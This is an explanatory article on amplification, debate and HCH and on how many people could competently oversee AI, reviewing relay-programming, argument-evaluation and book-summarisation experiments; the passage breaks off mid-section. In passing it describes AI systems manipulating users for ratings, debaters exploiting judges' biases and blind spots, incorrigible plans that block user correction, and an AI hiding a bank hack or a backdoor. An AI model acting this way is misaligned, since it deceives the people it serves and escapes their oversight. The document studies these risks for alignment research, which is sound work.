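# How many people could competently oversee AI in amplification and debate schemes

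## What a human overseer does in amplification and debate

Engineers often train AI systems on human judgment. A person demonstrates a task or picks out the system's better attempts, and training adjusts the system toward what the person demonstrated or preferred. This works only as long as the person can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is research on how to keep the training signal reliable when the work is too hard for the person to check.

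Iterated amplification and debate are early proposals for overseeing AI, both from 2018. In iterated amplification, a human overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. In debate, two AIs argue for rival answers and the overseer picks the winner. In both schemes, the overseer does a small piece of thinking that the training procedure multiplies many times over, including any mistakes. So it matters who could do that thinking well, and how many such people there are.

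### Why rating the answers stops working

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can still contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Others she cannot perform but can judge, as when she can tell a robot's good backflip from a bad one without being able to steer the robot through it. On harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for her to find. A second AI could point the flaws out, but she would then have to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard for her. In the board game Go, for example, only a player of roughly the same strength as the program AlphaZero can say whether a move it proposes is any good.

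*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses larger tasks, such as setting economic policy, securing a big computer network and designing a transit system. In principle, a rater could judge this work by waiting for the results, but a transit system would take about ten years to produce each data point, which is far too slow for training. The usual substitute is a quick measure that tends to correlate with what people want, but this causes problems when a system optimises the measure hard. If the measure is user-reported satisfaction, for instance, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The ratings of a human who can no longer check the work are also a measure of this kind, because they depend on how good the answer looks.

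### One round of amplification

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?", which can also illustrate amplification. The overseer, whom Christiano and colleagues call H, has a model, X, to help her answer it. She might first ask X which places are warm in January, read the reply, and then ask what a week in each would cost. Next she asks which of them the traveller can enter with the documents he has. After a fixed number of these subquestions, she writes her answer.

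In the next step, called distillation, engineers train X on pairs of questions and final answers, so that the new X can quickly and directly give the kind of answer that the old X could reach only with H directing several copies of it. The next round starts with the better X. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes the scheme as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

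At first X answers at random, so H works without help. She can still answer easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers, which helps her answer slightly harder ones. The gain per round may be small. Christiano and colleagues note that X still has something to learn from even if ten copies of it under H's direction do only 10 per cent better than one copy. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a non-profit that studied how people split up tasks, imagined a worker in H's role having 15 minutes for each short task. A procedure would have to combine many of these tasks to produce, for example, advice on investing $100,000 for the most social good.

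H does not need to be present for every question. A second model learns to imitate her decisions (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the replies) and then replaces her in producing most of the training data. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Each type of puzzle took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, compared with tens of millions of worked examples for ordinary supervised training. They expect realistic tasks to need far more. Still, a modest number of good overseers could support a lot of training this way. H was a hand-written program in these experiments, so they provide no evidence that such overseers exist. Christiano and colleagues say the results leave open whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

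Suppose H is careless and never asks about documents. She recommends Bali to a man without a passport. X learns to do the same, and in a later round it gives H that advice as the finished answer to one part of a bigger question, where she has no particular reason to check it again. Small error rates compound quickly under these conditions. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, works through the case of a model that goes wrong 1 per cent of the time. If a result depends on ten of the model's decisions and any single failure makes the result wrong, the failure rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. For a hundred decisions, it is about 63 per cent. One remedy CeSIA lists is to run several copies and take a majority vote. This helps to the extent that the copies err independently, but copies that all learned from one person will tend to miss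 the same things she does.

### HCH, the idealised limit

With perfect training and endless rounds, X would behave like an enormous tree of copies of H. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), by Paul Christiano, first author of the amplification paper, calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for the title. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Consulting it therefore amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies. For the vacation question, the Hugh at the top asks one copy whether Bali would suit, that copy asks another about entry rules, and a copy further down gets a question small enough to answer without consulting anyone.

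HCH could not be built, but it shows what amplification aims at when there is no training error and the outcome depends on the person. Christiano hopes that buildable approximations would stay true to the person's considered judgment, provided the human is "suitably prudent and wise". Vaniver, a commenter on the post, describes one of the simplest ways to fail. If the human passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of copies that never do any work.

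Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a limited tree could achieve, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. paulfchristiano replied "Depends on the human" and guessed that it was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, adding that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted this because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether short, partial efforts add up when no single copy understands the whole, not about the amount of labour, since such a tree holds about 1.1 billion copies of one person.

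*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two versions of the overseer's job by how easily a bad idea could spread between copies of her. In high-bandwidth oversight, she spends anywhere from 15 minutes to a day reading as much of the material as she can, and the main requirement is that she tries to be helpful. If a misleading argument or a blackmail threat wins her over once, that copy can pass it on to the others. Low-bandwidth oversight reduces this risk by showing her only inputs from a small fixed set, such as two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000. That makes 10⁸ possible inputs, a number that Christiano guessed would probably be safe. But she then has to work from fragments, without the common sense that comes from seeing the whole task, and a lookup table could do her job. Someone has to work out explicitly, in advance, how to reason well in such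 small pieces, and people who would do fine as high-bandwidth overseers may be no good at that.

### Debate

Debate requires less initiative from the human overseer than amplification does. In Irving and colleagues' version, debate is a zero-sum game between two AIs. Both see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

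Asked where someone should go on vacation, the first AI says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no further objection, it concedes and the judge declares the second the winner. The judge never sees the full list of considerations about beaches, flights and prices. She doesn't need to if both AIs are strong, because each will have picked the most damaging objection it could find. If that objection doesn't rule out Bali, the others presumably wouldn't have either. Engineers train the AIs on who wins, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without a debate.

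All this depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. The judge in the analogy is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes an answer x and H only checks it, the pair can settle the larger class NP, the questions of the form ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent who may reply y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first AI wins only if some x survives every possible y. If the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. H is no more powerful in this case than when it works alone. But the theorem allows a different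 H to be chosen for each problem, and H follows every step without error, so the result is little evidence of how well a person who may be tired or biased would judge.

In the same paper's measured experiment, the judge was again not a human but a program, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent with random pixels to 88.9 per cent when two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues also played a cat-or-dog version informally among people. The honest side usually won, but the researchers left a formal trial for later.

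A human judge might fail because of belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes, whatever their logic. For example, a judge who wants to go to Bali may dismiss the argument that she has a passport problem. If judges do this often, the AIs learn to tell people what they want to hear. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) says that with a weak enough judge, the best debater could turn out "quite malicious". It also conjectures that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it.

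The judge's job still looks easier to fill than H's job in amplification. More people may be able to follow a good argument than to plan a good investigation, and Irving and colleagues point out that debate can work even where no human could think of the right subquestions, because the debaters look for the weak points themselves. But the debaters are trained only to win the judge over, so this advantage could shrink a lot once they are very persuasive AIs.

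### How many people could do it

The question is how many adults could do one of these jobs well, with or without training. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises nearly the same question for debate, including whether a randomly chosen, untrained judge would produce an aligned AI, whether tests can identify good judges, and whether training can produce more of them. The later *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that its system is safe, includes "good human input" among its assumptions. This means that the human inputs must reward correct answers reliably enough over the questions that people judge. A developer who wants to use that argument has to find people whose input meets this standard.

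If nobody can oversee competently, recruiting and screening are wasted effort, and the developer has to change the human's role in the scheme or abandon it. This is a real possibility, since *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether some effective kinds of reasoning are beyond human understanding, however large the team. If the share of competent people is tiny, say one adult in 100,000 (an illustrative number), a country of 50 million adults still has 500 of them, and the developer has to find them and screen out people who merely test well. If the share is large, ordinary hiring and a modest screening test would be enough, and the developer could turn to other weak points, such as whether the training works.

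For a developer, the difference between having no suitable overseers and having very few probably matters most, because a few hundred good overseers and a model that imitates them might be enough. This difference is also the hardest to detect. If one person in 100,000 were suitable, a random sample of a thousand people would include no suitable overseer 99 times out of 100.

There appears to be no published numerical estimate of the share of people who could competently oversee AI in these schemes. Researchers have described the share in words, sometimes as close to zero, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* leaves open whether people in general are above or below the threshold for competent oversight.

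To estimate how many people could competently oversee AI, an investigator must first set a minimum standard, because without one a test can only rank people. The investigator then tests how well people split questions and judge arguments, and converts the scores into a share of the population. This conversion takes some care because the people who take such tests are seldom a random sample. The investigator can then adjust the share for what training, teamwork and AI assistance add. Finally, the same overseers judge arguments that an AI has optimised to mislead them, and the investigator counts how many still meet the standard.

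## Setting the bar for competence

The share of people who could oversee an AI well depends on what job they are given and how low their error rate must be. Most careful adults might be able to do some versions of the job, while only a few researchers might be able to do others.

### Overseers, judges and users

Researchers who discuss "the human" in these schemes can mean the overseer who splits questions in amplification, the judge in debate, or the end user. The end user is the person the finished system serves, such as a traveller asking where to go on vacation, and may never see a subquestion or a debate.

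Christiano has said he usually pictures the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to google.com. The engineer trains a general question-answering system, and the finished product queries that system about what would help a particular visitor. The visitor needs no skill at oversight, so an estimate of the share of people who could oversee competently can leave users out. This helps the developer because it can choose its overseers but not its users.

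It also requires the overseer to work out what would help a stranger whose wishes may differ from hers. Christiano expects the product to serve visitors imperfectly because the engineers' own motives are imperfect. Company policy also limits what the product will do for visitors. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, pointed out that the system would presumably refuse to tell a visitor how to hack into a bank.

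### The skills each job needs

Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example of splitting a question into easier ones. An AI assistant cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The overseer first asks how to measure solubility and learns that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. She needed very little chemistry, but she had to notice that she lacked a definition, ask about the same amount of water both times, and recognise when she had enough information to answer.

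A judge could leave most of that to the debaters. If one of them argued that salt wins because 360 is more than 2, she would only have to notice the units. The two jobs use similar skills in different ways:

| Skill | Splitting questions | Judging arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | Working out what the question asks before dividing it | Working out which claim the two sides dispute |
| Spotting a bad inference | Checking that the replies together support the answer | Checking that an objection, if true, really defeats the answer |
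| Knowing what one does not know | Asking for a missing fact instead of guessing it | Admitting that she cannot assess a point |
| Following a procedure | Using the agreed method even on dull subquestions | Applying the rules even when she likes the losing answer |
| Understanding corrigible decomposition | Choosing subquestions that leave the user in control | Matters mostly when the debate is about what an AI should do |

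The table leaves out subject knowledge because *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats it as separate from the ability to judge. A good judge may know nothing about a topic before the debate starts.

How strict the bar must be depends partly on whether overseers recognize what they don't know. The same paper argues that an AI can usually fall back safely on doing nothing and waiting for more information. If so, an overseer who often says "I don't know" does less harm than one who is confidently wrong, and a test should score them differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still lists as an open problem whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training, which it could do only if those raters are right more often.

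Corrigible decomposition is the least familiar skill of the five. An overseer who has to answer "What action does the user want me to take?" might split it into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders gives this sensible-looking split as an example of one that is not corrigible. The answer to the first subquestion will only approximate the user's values. The answer to the second is then whatever action scores best on that approximation, which could include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano would instead ask what to do given that V is the overseer's best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user.

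The two wordings are very similar, and people who knew the scheme well have missed the difference. Wei Dai reported that both he and Saunders had misread Christiano's explanation of this example. Christiano replied that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible either. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage it already, but he was mostly counting on theoretical progress. This exchange is weak evidence that the skill is rare, since a clearer explanation might have fixed the confusion, but it is better evidence that nobody could yet write the answer key for a test of the skill.

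Christiano does not count every bad outcome as a failure of corrigibility. Wei Dai imagined an AI that hacks into his bank after he asks it to make him some money, without knowing that he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected Dai to correct it. On this view, the bar can be fairly lenient about ordinary mistakes, which the user can still correct, but it has to be very strict about decompositions that take control away from the user.

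### How much the overseer gets to read

The skills an overseer needs also depend on how much material she sees. In high-bandwidth oversight, where she reads freely, Saunders thinks the main uncertainty is whether people can break tasks into pieces of a reasonable size. He asks whether someone could solve a textbook maths problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book.

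In low-bandwidth oversight, the size of the fixed input set limits how much she sees. Christiano thought 10⁸ inputs probably safe, but guessed that 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe. Saunders worked out what an overseer could see across that range:

- 10 to 38 words of typical English text
- phrases of 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000
- 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters
- 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades

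Ordinary English allows more words than arbitrary phrases because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it. Even at the unsafe end, the overseer reads only about one long sentence.

With so few possible inputs, the developer could replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a lookup table by recording her response to each input in advance. At 30 seconds per entry, a table with 10⁸ entries would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, or 400 people one year, which is expensive but possible. The overseer therefore cannot do anything that the table could not. If she seems to need intuition or experience to handle a task, someone has to turn that intuition into explicit steps first.

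Saunders writes that this work includes finding ways to split tasks into tiny pieces that are both useful and corrigible, and making the vague idea of corrigibility precise enough to check. It also requires knowing how to do philosophy by explicit rules, so that the system does not go wrong on hard questions about values or decisions. A high-bandwidth overseer could handle some of this as it came up, using her common sense. In the low-bandwidth version, the work has to be finished before anyone starts, so whoever writes the procedure needs most of the skill.

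Some abilities disappear altogether. A fluent translator uses knowledge that she cannot put into words and can only apply by reading the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that the translation will get worse if nobody sees the whole sentence, and that the system may rely on a dictionary or on outside translators. Wei Dai worried that people's understanding of how to be helpful is just as hard to put into words. An overseer working from fragments might then take requests too literally without noticing.

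Christiano's forecast leaves open which skill will be scarce. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that amplification, if it works well, would run on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and 50 per cent that it would run on a messier core learned from humans. In the first case, the number of people who could write down the core might matter far more than the number who could follow it. Tests of ordinary high-bandwidth overseers would still be useful. Saunders argues that if people cannot split up tasks when they can read freely, they will not manage it when they see only fragments.

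### Writing the procedure and following it

Saunders also argues that people should not picture HCH as just Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. He compares three ways of filling the human's place in the tree.

The first is the Mechanical Turk picture, in which a worker gets a question in plain language, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other workers. The case for its safety is that the workers mean well and reason as people normally do, in messages that others can read. Saunders would still find it hard to trust such a system as it grew, because the workers might accidentally hand control to an unsafe process.

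Alternatively, a team of AI safety researchers could write a lookup table covering 100 million queries, with subquestions for each and simple code to combine the replies. Any test of competence would then apply to the table, since this version has no worker.

Saunders's remaining option is an overseer's manual. The research team writes instructions for splitting questions safely, and a hired worker studies and applies them while the team monitors the work. Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could write out a German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any such sentence they see. The worker is in effect a compressed version of a table that is too long to write, and can also do a few things the table can't, such as understand a question with a typo.

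A commenter objected that with the table, and possibly the manual, amplification lost one of its main attractions, that researchers would not have to foresee every important problem in reasoning before building the system. Saunders partly agreed, but said a team could at least build in a lot of redundancy, such as misspelled versions of every question and a thousand different sanity checks.

The number of people who could do the job differs greatly between these arrangements. In the Mechanical Turk arrangement, it depends on the share of workers with good judgment. With a manual, it depends on the share of people who can follow good instructions reliably, which might be large, and the share who can write them, which might be tiny. Having few writers would not matter much if one team could write a manual for everyone. No team knows how to do that yet, and testing workers won't show whether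 one could.

### What a team of overseers could understand

Even a perfectly careful overseer might face questions that no number of copies of her could answer. Christiano's *Capability amplification* gives the example of a group that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, where each member works for one day and has never encountered calculus. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who must still write correct individual sentences. Christiano says this "sounds like a hard problem".

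He calls a barrier of this kind an obstruction. Formally, an obstruction is a division of all the policies an AI could follow into a low group and a high group, such that amplification can never turn a policy from the low group into one at least as good as any policy in the high group. A policy here is a rule for what to do in response to each input. If the barrier for a task lies above everyone's ability, nobody can competently oversee that task, and if it lies below nearly everyone's, it excludes almost nobody. Testing individuals helps a developer decide whom to hire only if the barrier falls in between.

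Christiano thinks some obstructions do not matter. An amplified system might fail to learn much about human values, because no overseer can explain them in a day. He argues that it could still keep up with its competitors, stay under human control, and learn more about those values later. If he is right, the overseer does not need deep insight into ethics, but a system without that insight would have to be very cautious in the meantime or risk doing terrible things.

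He calls the absence of such gaps universality. Roughly, a team of overseers is universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation it examines. Suppose an AI proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the AI's methods were good enough to make the backdoor work, a universal team examining the AI would know about it.

To make this precise, Christiano compares two sets of beliefs from the point of view of an evaluator. Write 𝔼 for the evaluator's expectations, 𝔼₁ for the team's and 𝔼₂ for those one could reasonably attribute to the AI. The team's beliefs dominate the AI's if

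𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, the evaluator sides with the team whatever she learns about what each believes. If the team puts the chance that a bridge will fail at 30 per cent and the AI puts it at 5 per cent, she goes with 30. The team is universal if this holds for every computation it might have to examine, not just for one AI.

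Universality is a very high bar, and whether a scheme meets it depends on who is evaluating. Christiano says a debate he judges might be universal from his own point of view, but one judged by someone else could not be unless he believed that person knew everything he knows. He also doubts that people who receive arbitrary complex inputs would behave well enough to be universal, but restricting them to small inputs takes away some of what they know. He calls the definition preliminary. Because it covers every kind of reasoning, a test could only rule a person out. It would do so if teams of people like her, given plenty of time, repeatedly failed at some kind of reasoning that works.

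### The threshold model

The bar for ordinary judges needs to be measurable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests where to look for one with its threshold model, in which debate helps judges above some level of ability and fails below it. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know which to check does better with an honest debater to guide her. A biased judge may also do better if she changes her mind when someone points out the bias. But if she accepts misleading evidence and then rejects the argument that exposes it, more debate makes her judgments worse.

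If there is a sharp threshold, the share of competent judges is the fraction of people above it. But the paper calls this model "only intuition" and gives two ways it could be wrong. First, the region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. An investigator would then have to pick a cut-off, such as judging 95 per cent of debates correctly, and the share would depend heavily on that choice. Second, the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. One person might then be competent to judge debates about tax law but not medical ethics, and a single figure for the population would mean very little.

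### How errors compound

Simple arithmetic shows how strict the bar could be for amplification. Suppose an overseer splits a question into three, and copies of her split each part into three for two more rounds. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 steps. If each step goes wrong with the same probability e, errors are independent, and any error spoils the final answer, the chance of a correct answer is (1 − e)⁴⁰. One more round of splitting adds 81 steps, bringing the total to 121.

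| Error rate per step | Chance of success, 40 steps | Chance of success, 121 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% |
| 1% | 67% | 30% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.2% |

This tree would nearly always fail with an overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time, although that accuracy would earn a good mark in most exams. For the tree to succeed 90 per cent of the time over 40 steps, she could make only about one error in every 380 steps. To be 95 per cent confident that she is this reliable, a tester would have to watch her complete about 1,100 steps without a mistake, which would take seven working weeks at 15 minutes a step.

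If a person working alone would get the whole question right half the time, the 40-step tree is more accurate than she is only when her error rate per step is below about 1.7 per cent. For 121 steps, the threshold is about 0.6 per cent. So in this model, longer questions need better overseers.

The model overstates the effect of errors in some ways. Many errors do no damage, and others are easy to catch. Most overseers would ask again if told that 360 tonnes of salt dissolve in a litre of water. If only one error in five spoils the answer, an overseer with a 5 per cent error rate succeeds 67 per cent of the time instead of 13. Majority votes can correct some of the remaining errors. The steps also differ in difficulty and importance. Questions at the bottom of the tree should be easier than those at the top, and a bad first split can waste the other 39 steps.

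Independence is the least realistic assumption, because all the copies come from one person. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors. Suppose an overseer gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, all involving one kind of question, and that these questions fill 1 per cent of trees and never appear in the rest. Then 99 per cent of the trees succeed, rather than 67 per cent, but repeating the work never fixes the remaining 1 per cent.

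Training can make such blind spots matter more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI systems to do safety research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates the systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also argues that errors are likely to be more correlated among AI systems than among people, because the systems share weights, data and training processes. An overseer's average error rate could therefore look acceptable even if she misses the errors that matter.

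Debate needs far fewer correct human steps. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the debaters follow one path down the tree until they reach something a human can check, so the judge doesn't have to visit every branch. A path through the 40-step tree has only four steps. Even if the judge had to get all four right, she would succeed 81 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent error rate at each step, and 96 per cent of the time with a 1 per cent error rate.

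But this assumes that her error rate stays the same on the path that the debaters choose. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from UK AISI, states the bar as an assumption that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. That distribution could be the questions people normally get, or the questions that come up once the debaters have learned to play well. A judge who is wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the questions she sees in a debate, if the debaters steer towards that 1 per cent.

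The post proposes a protocol that tolerates some of these errors. One debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may replace the human's answers to up to a fraction ε of the possible questions with any others, so the defender can win only with an argument that survives errors in any such set of questions. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, and it means that the human does not have to answer every question correctly. A commenter pointed out that all the questions relevant to a narrow topic might fit inside that fraction, in which case the attacker could block even a true claim.

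The commenter also asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human's. One reply suggested checking the human against teams of experts who take more time, which requires knowing μ. Another option was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little, although the reply conceded that this "isn't amazing". This would set the bar by how much capability the developer can give up, with no guarantee that real people's errors stay below ε. A developer willing to give up more could tolerate a larger ε, so more people would qualify as overseers.

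## Testing people at splitting questions and combining answers

Testing how well people split questions doesn't require any AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends experiments in which people play the parts of AI systems, so that researchers can study problems that machine learning cannot yet handle. For amplification, this means replacing the copies of one overseer with a group of people. Each person gets a small piece of a problem and a few minutes to work on it, and may not discuss the rest with anyone. The investigator then combines their work and compares the final answer with a known one. Ought called the study of this method "factored cognition".

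The ban on shared context makes this different from ordinary teamwork, where everyone knows the goal and can speak up when a piece of work no longer serves it. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a subtask self-contained if someone could solve it without knowing the larger task. For example, someone helping with a hard physics problem might get a piece of algebra and never learn that physics was involved.

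A wrong final answer could mean that the workers lacked skill, that someone split the problem badly, or that nobody could have split it well. To find out which, the investigator can change one thing at a time. If other people succeed with the same pieces, the original workers probably lacked skill. If the same workers succeed with different pieces, the original split was bad. If they can solve the whole problem alone in an afternoon but every attempt to split it fails, the problem may be unsuited to splitting.

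To estimate how many people can split questions well, an investigator would give many people the same problems to split and equally good helpers. If some people succeed repeatedly while others fail, splitting is a skill the investigator can measure. None of the experiments below did this.

### Relay programming

From September to November 2018, Goldhaber and Evans, with input from Ought, asked programmers to solve mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler in relays. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes to work on the code and a page of notes, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a relay had succeeded.

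The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The relays took 48 hours of work in total. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind.

Many of the relays were short, so these results are weaker evidence against splitting than they appear. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, about what one person would have needed alone, and 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans expected relays to be much slower than solo work, so some of the unsolved problems may just have needed more turns.

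More turns did not always help. The longest relay had 41 players and took nearly seven hours. One wrong line of code was still there at the end because ten-minute turns were too short to find it in a long program, though any of the players might have found it with an hour to read. One participant recalled opening some problems to find a ten-page document that took the whole turn to read and had no clear next step.

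The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. One problem needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Whoever isolated that step had split the problem well. Other players began labelling their notes so that their successors would know what to skip, and in at least one document they proposed spending whole turns tidying up. So some volunteers could do parts of the overseer's job, but the relay could not show how many, because a good player who inherited ten pages of confusing notes would look just as unproductive as a poor one.

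Goldhaber said afterwards that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty. To find out which, the organisers could have run several relays on each problem and had similar players work on it alone. The players would also have needed practice, since few had worked this way before. Even then, the relay would have been a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could read the original problem and all the notes.

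### Judging one step at a time

Ought's later experiments set stricter limits on how much context each person saw. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether a group could evaluate an argument if each person saw only one step of it. An Ought employee, called the expert, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it, using subclaims that were each supported by short quotes from the review. A different expert added quotes that seemed to count against each step.

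Participants who had not read the review then estimated how likely one step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. When participants saw a claim without evidence, their median estimate of the probability that it was true was 50 per cent, for true and false claims alike. With subclaims and quotes, the group classified 34 of the 49 correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true ones.

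That result depends on a scoring rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. The rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave it was below 23 per cent, so one very sceptical participant could get an argument rejected. When Ought used the middle estimate and a cut-off of 75 per cent instead, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. Arguments with subclaims also did not clearly outperform arguments with only quotes, so there is little evidence here that more splitting helped.

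Under a third scoring rule, the group accepted nine false claims. Ought found that in eight of them, participants had missed that part of the claim had no evidence behind it. One claim was that Ebert was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that he was excited about the film spreading, but he valued its artistic view of history rather than its political statement.

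The participants deserve some of the blame, since a more careful reader might have noticed the gap. But Ought also judged that individual steps were too complex in seven of the eight cases. And the expert arguing against the claim could only quote the review, which made it hard to point out that something was missing. Ought could test how much the participants were at fault by giving the same people simpler steps and rebuttals in plain words.

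The group also rejected 12 true claims under this rule. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of these rejections, even though the experts had picked claims that suited short arguments. This is some evidence that splitting is hard even for people who think about it professionally, like Ought's staff. However, Ought expected feedback and a second reviewer to prevent some of these mistakes.

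Participants often disagreed widely about the same step. This could mean that some were much better judges than others or, as Ought suspected, that the instructions were unclear. Checking whether the same people were right on step after step would help distinguish these explanations. Ought could have made this comparison because several people judged every step, but its analysis pools their estimates.

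### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels without people having to split anything. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words each. The model summarised the passages, and the program joined neighbouring summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, into new texts for the model to summarise. This continued, usually for three levels above the passages, until one summary covered the book.

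Human labellers provided the training signal by writing summaries for some of these texts and choosing the better of two model summaries for others. They were fluent in English, earned an hourly wage and went through fairly extensive training. A labeller took about six and a half minutes to read and summarise a passage, but more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, so splitting made the supervision much cheaper.

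To measure summary quality, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two labellers read each one in full. The labellers gave 6 out of 7 to just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries and to some human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

The way the program split the books caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance. A careful person who saw only that passage could easily have made the same mistake. If a labeller gets such a passage wrong but corrects herself after reading the chapter, the split caused the error.

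The labellers could do little about errors of this kind because they were told to judge each summary only against the text it summarised. If a lower-level summary mentioned a proposal, a higher-level summary that repeated it counted as accurate. Errors accumulated in this way, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues thought letting labellers consult the original book might have helped, but their models could not process that much text at once.

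Some of the difficulty comes from novels themselves. A writer may build resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, none important enough to include in a summary of its chapter. Even a better way of splitting the book might lose this theme. The training also had problems unrelated to splitting. The last large model was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain why.

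The labellers do not seem to have been the main problem, but the study did not test how good they were. They agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so any measure of their reliability would also reflect the quality of those summaries.

Other projects did not try to split the work. The team that built *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions using a web browser, did not expect to find a straightforward way to divide its labelling tasks into much simpler ones. It gave people the whole task, and most of those it hired had a university degree.

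### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

*Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* uses "amplification" to mean extending the work of one trusted researcher. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, known for checking claims in non-fiction books, chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, plus one about the book's overall reliability. One of the ten was that Britain's legal climate had favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's had.

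Van Nostrand spent three minutes on a first estimate of how accurate each claim was. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She had time to investigate only eight of the claims and picked them at random, so the forecasters had a reason to take every claim seriously.

Nineteen of the forecasters came from a mailing list that the organisers had built through forecasting platforms and events connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some had excellent forecasting records. The organisers later recruited a comparison group of online crowdworkers, who were paid about $15 an hour.

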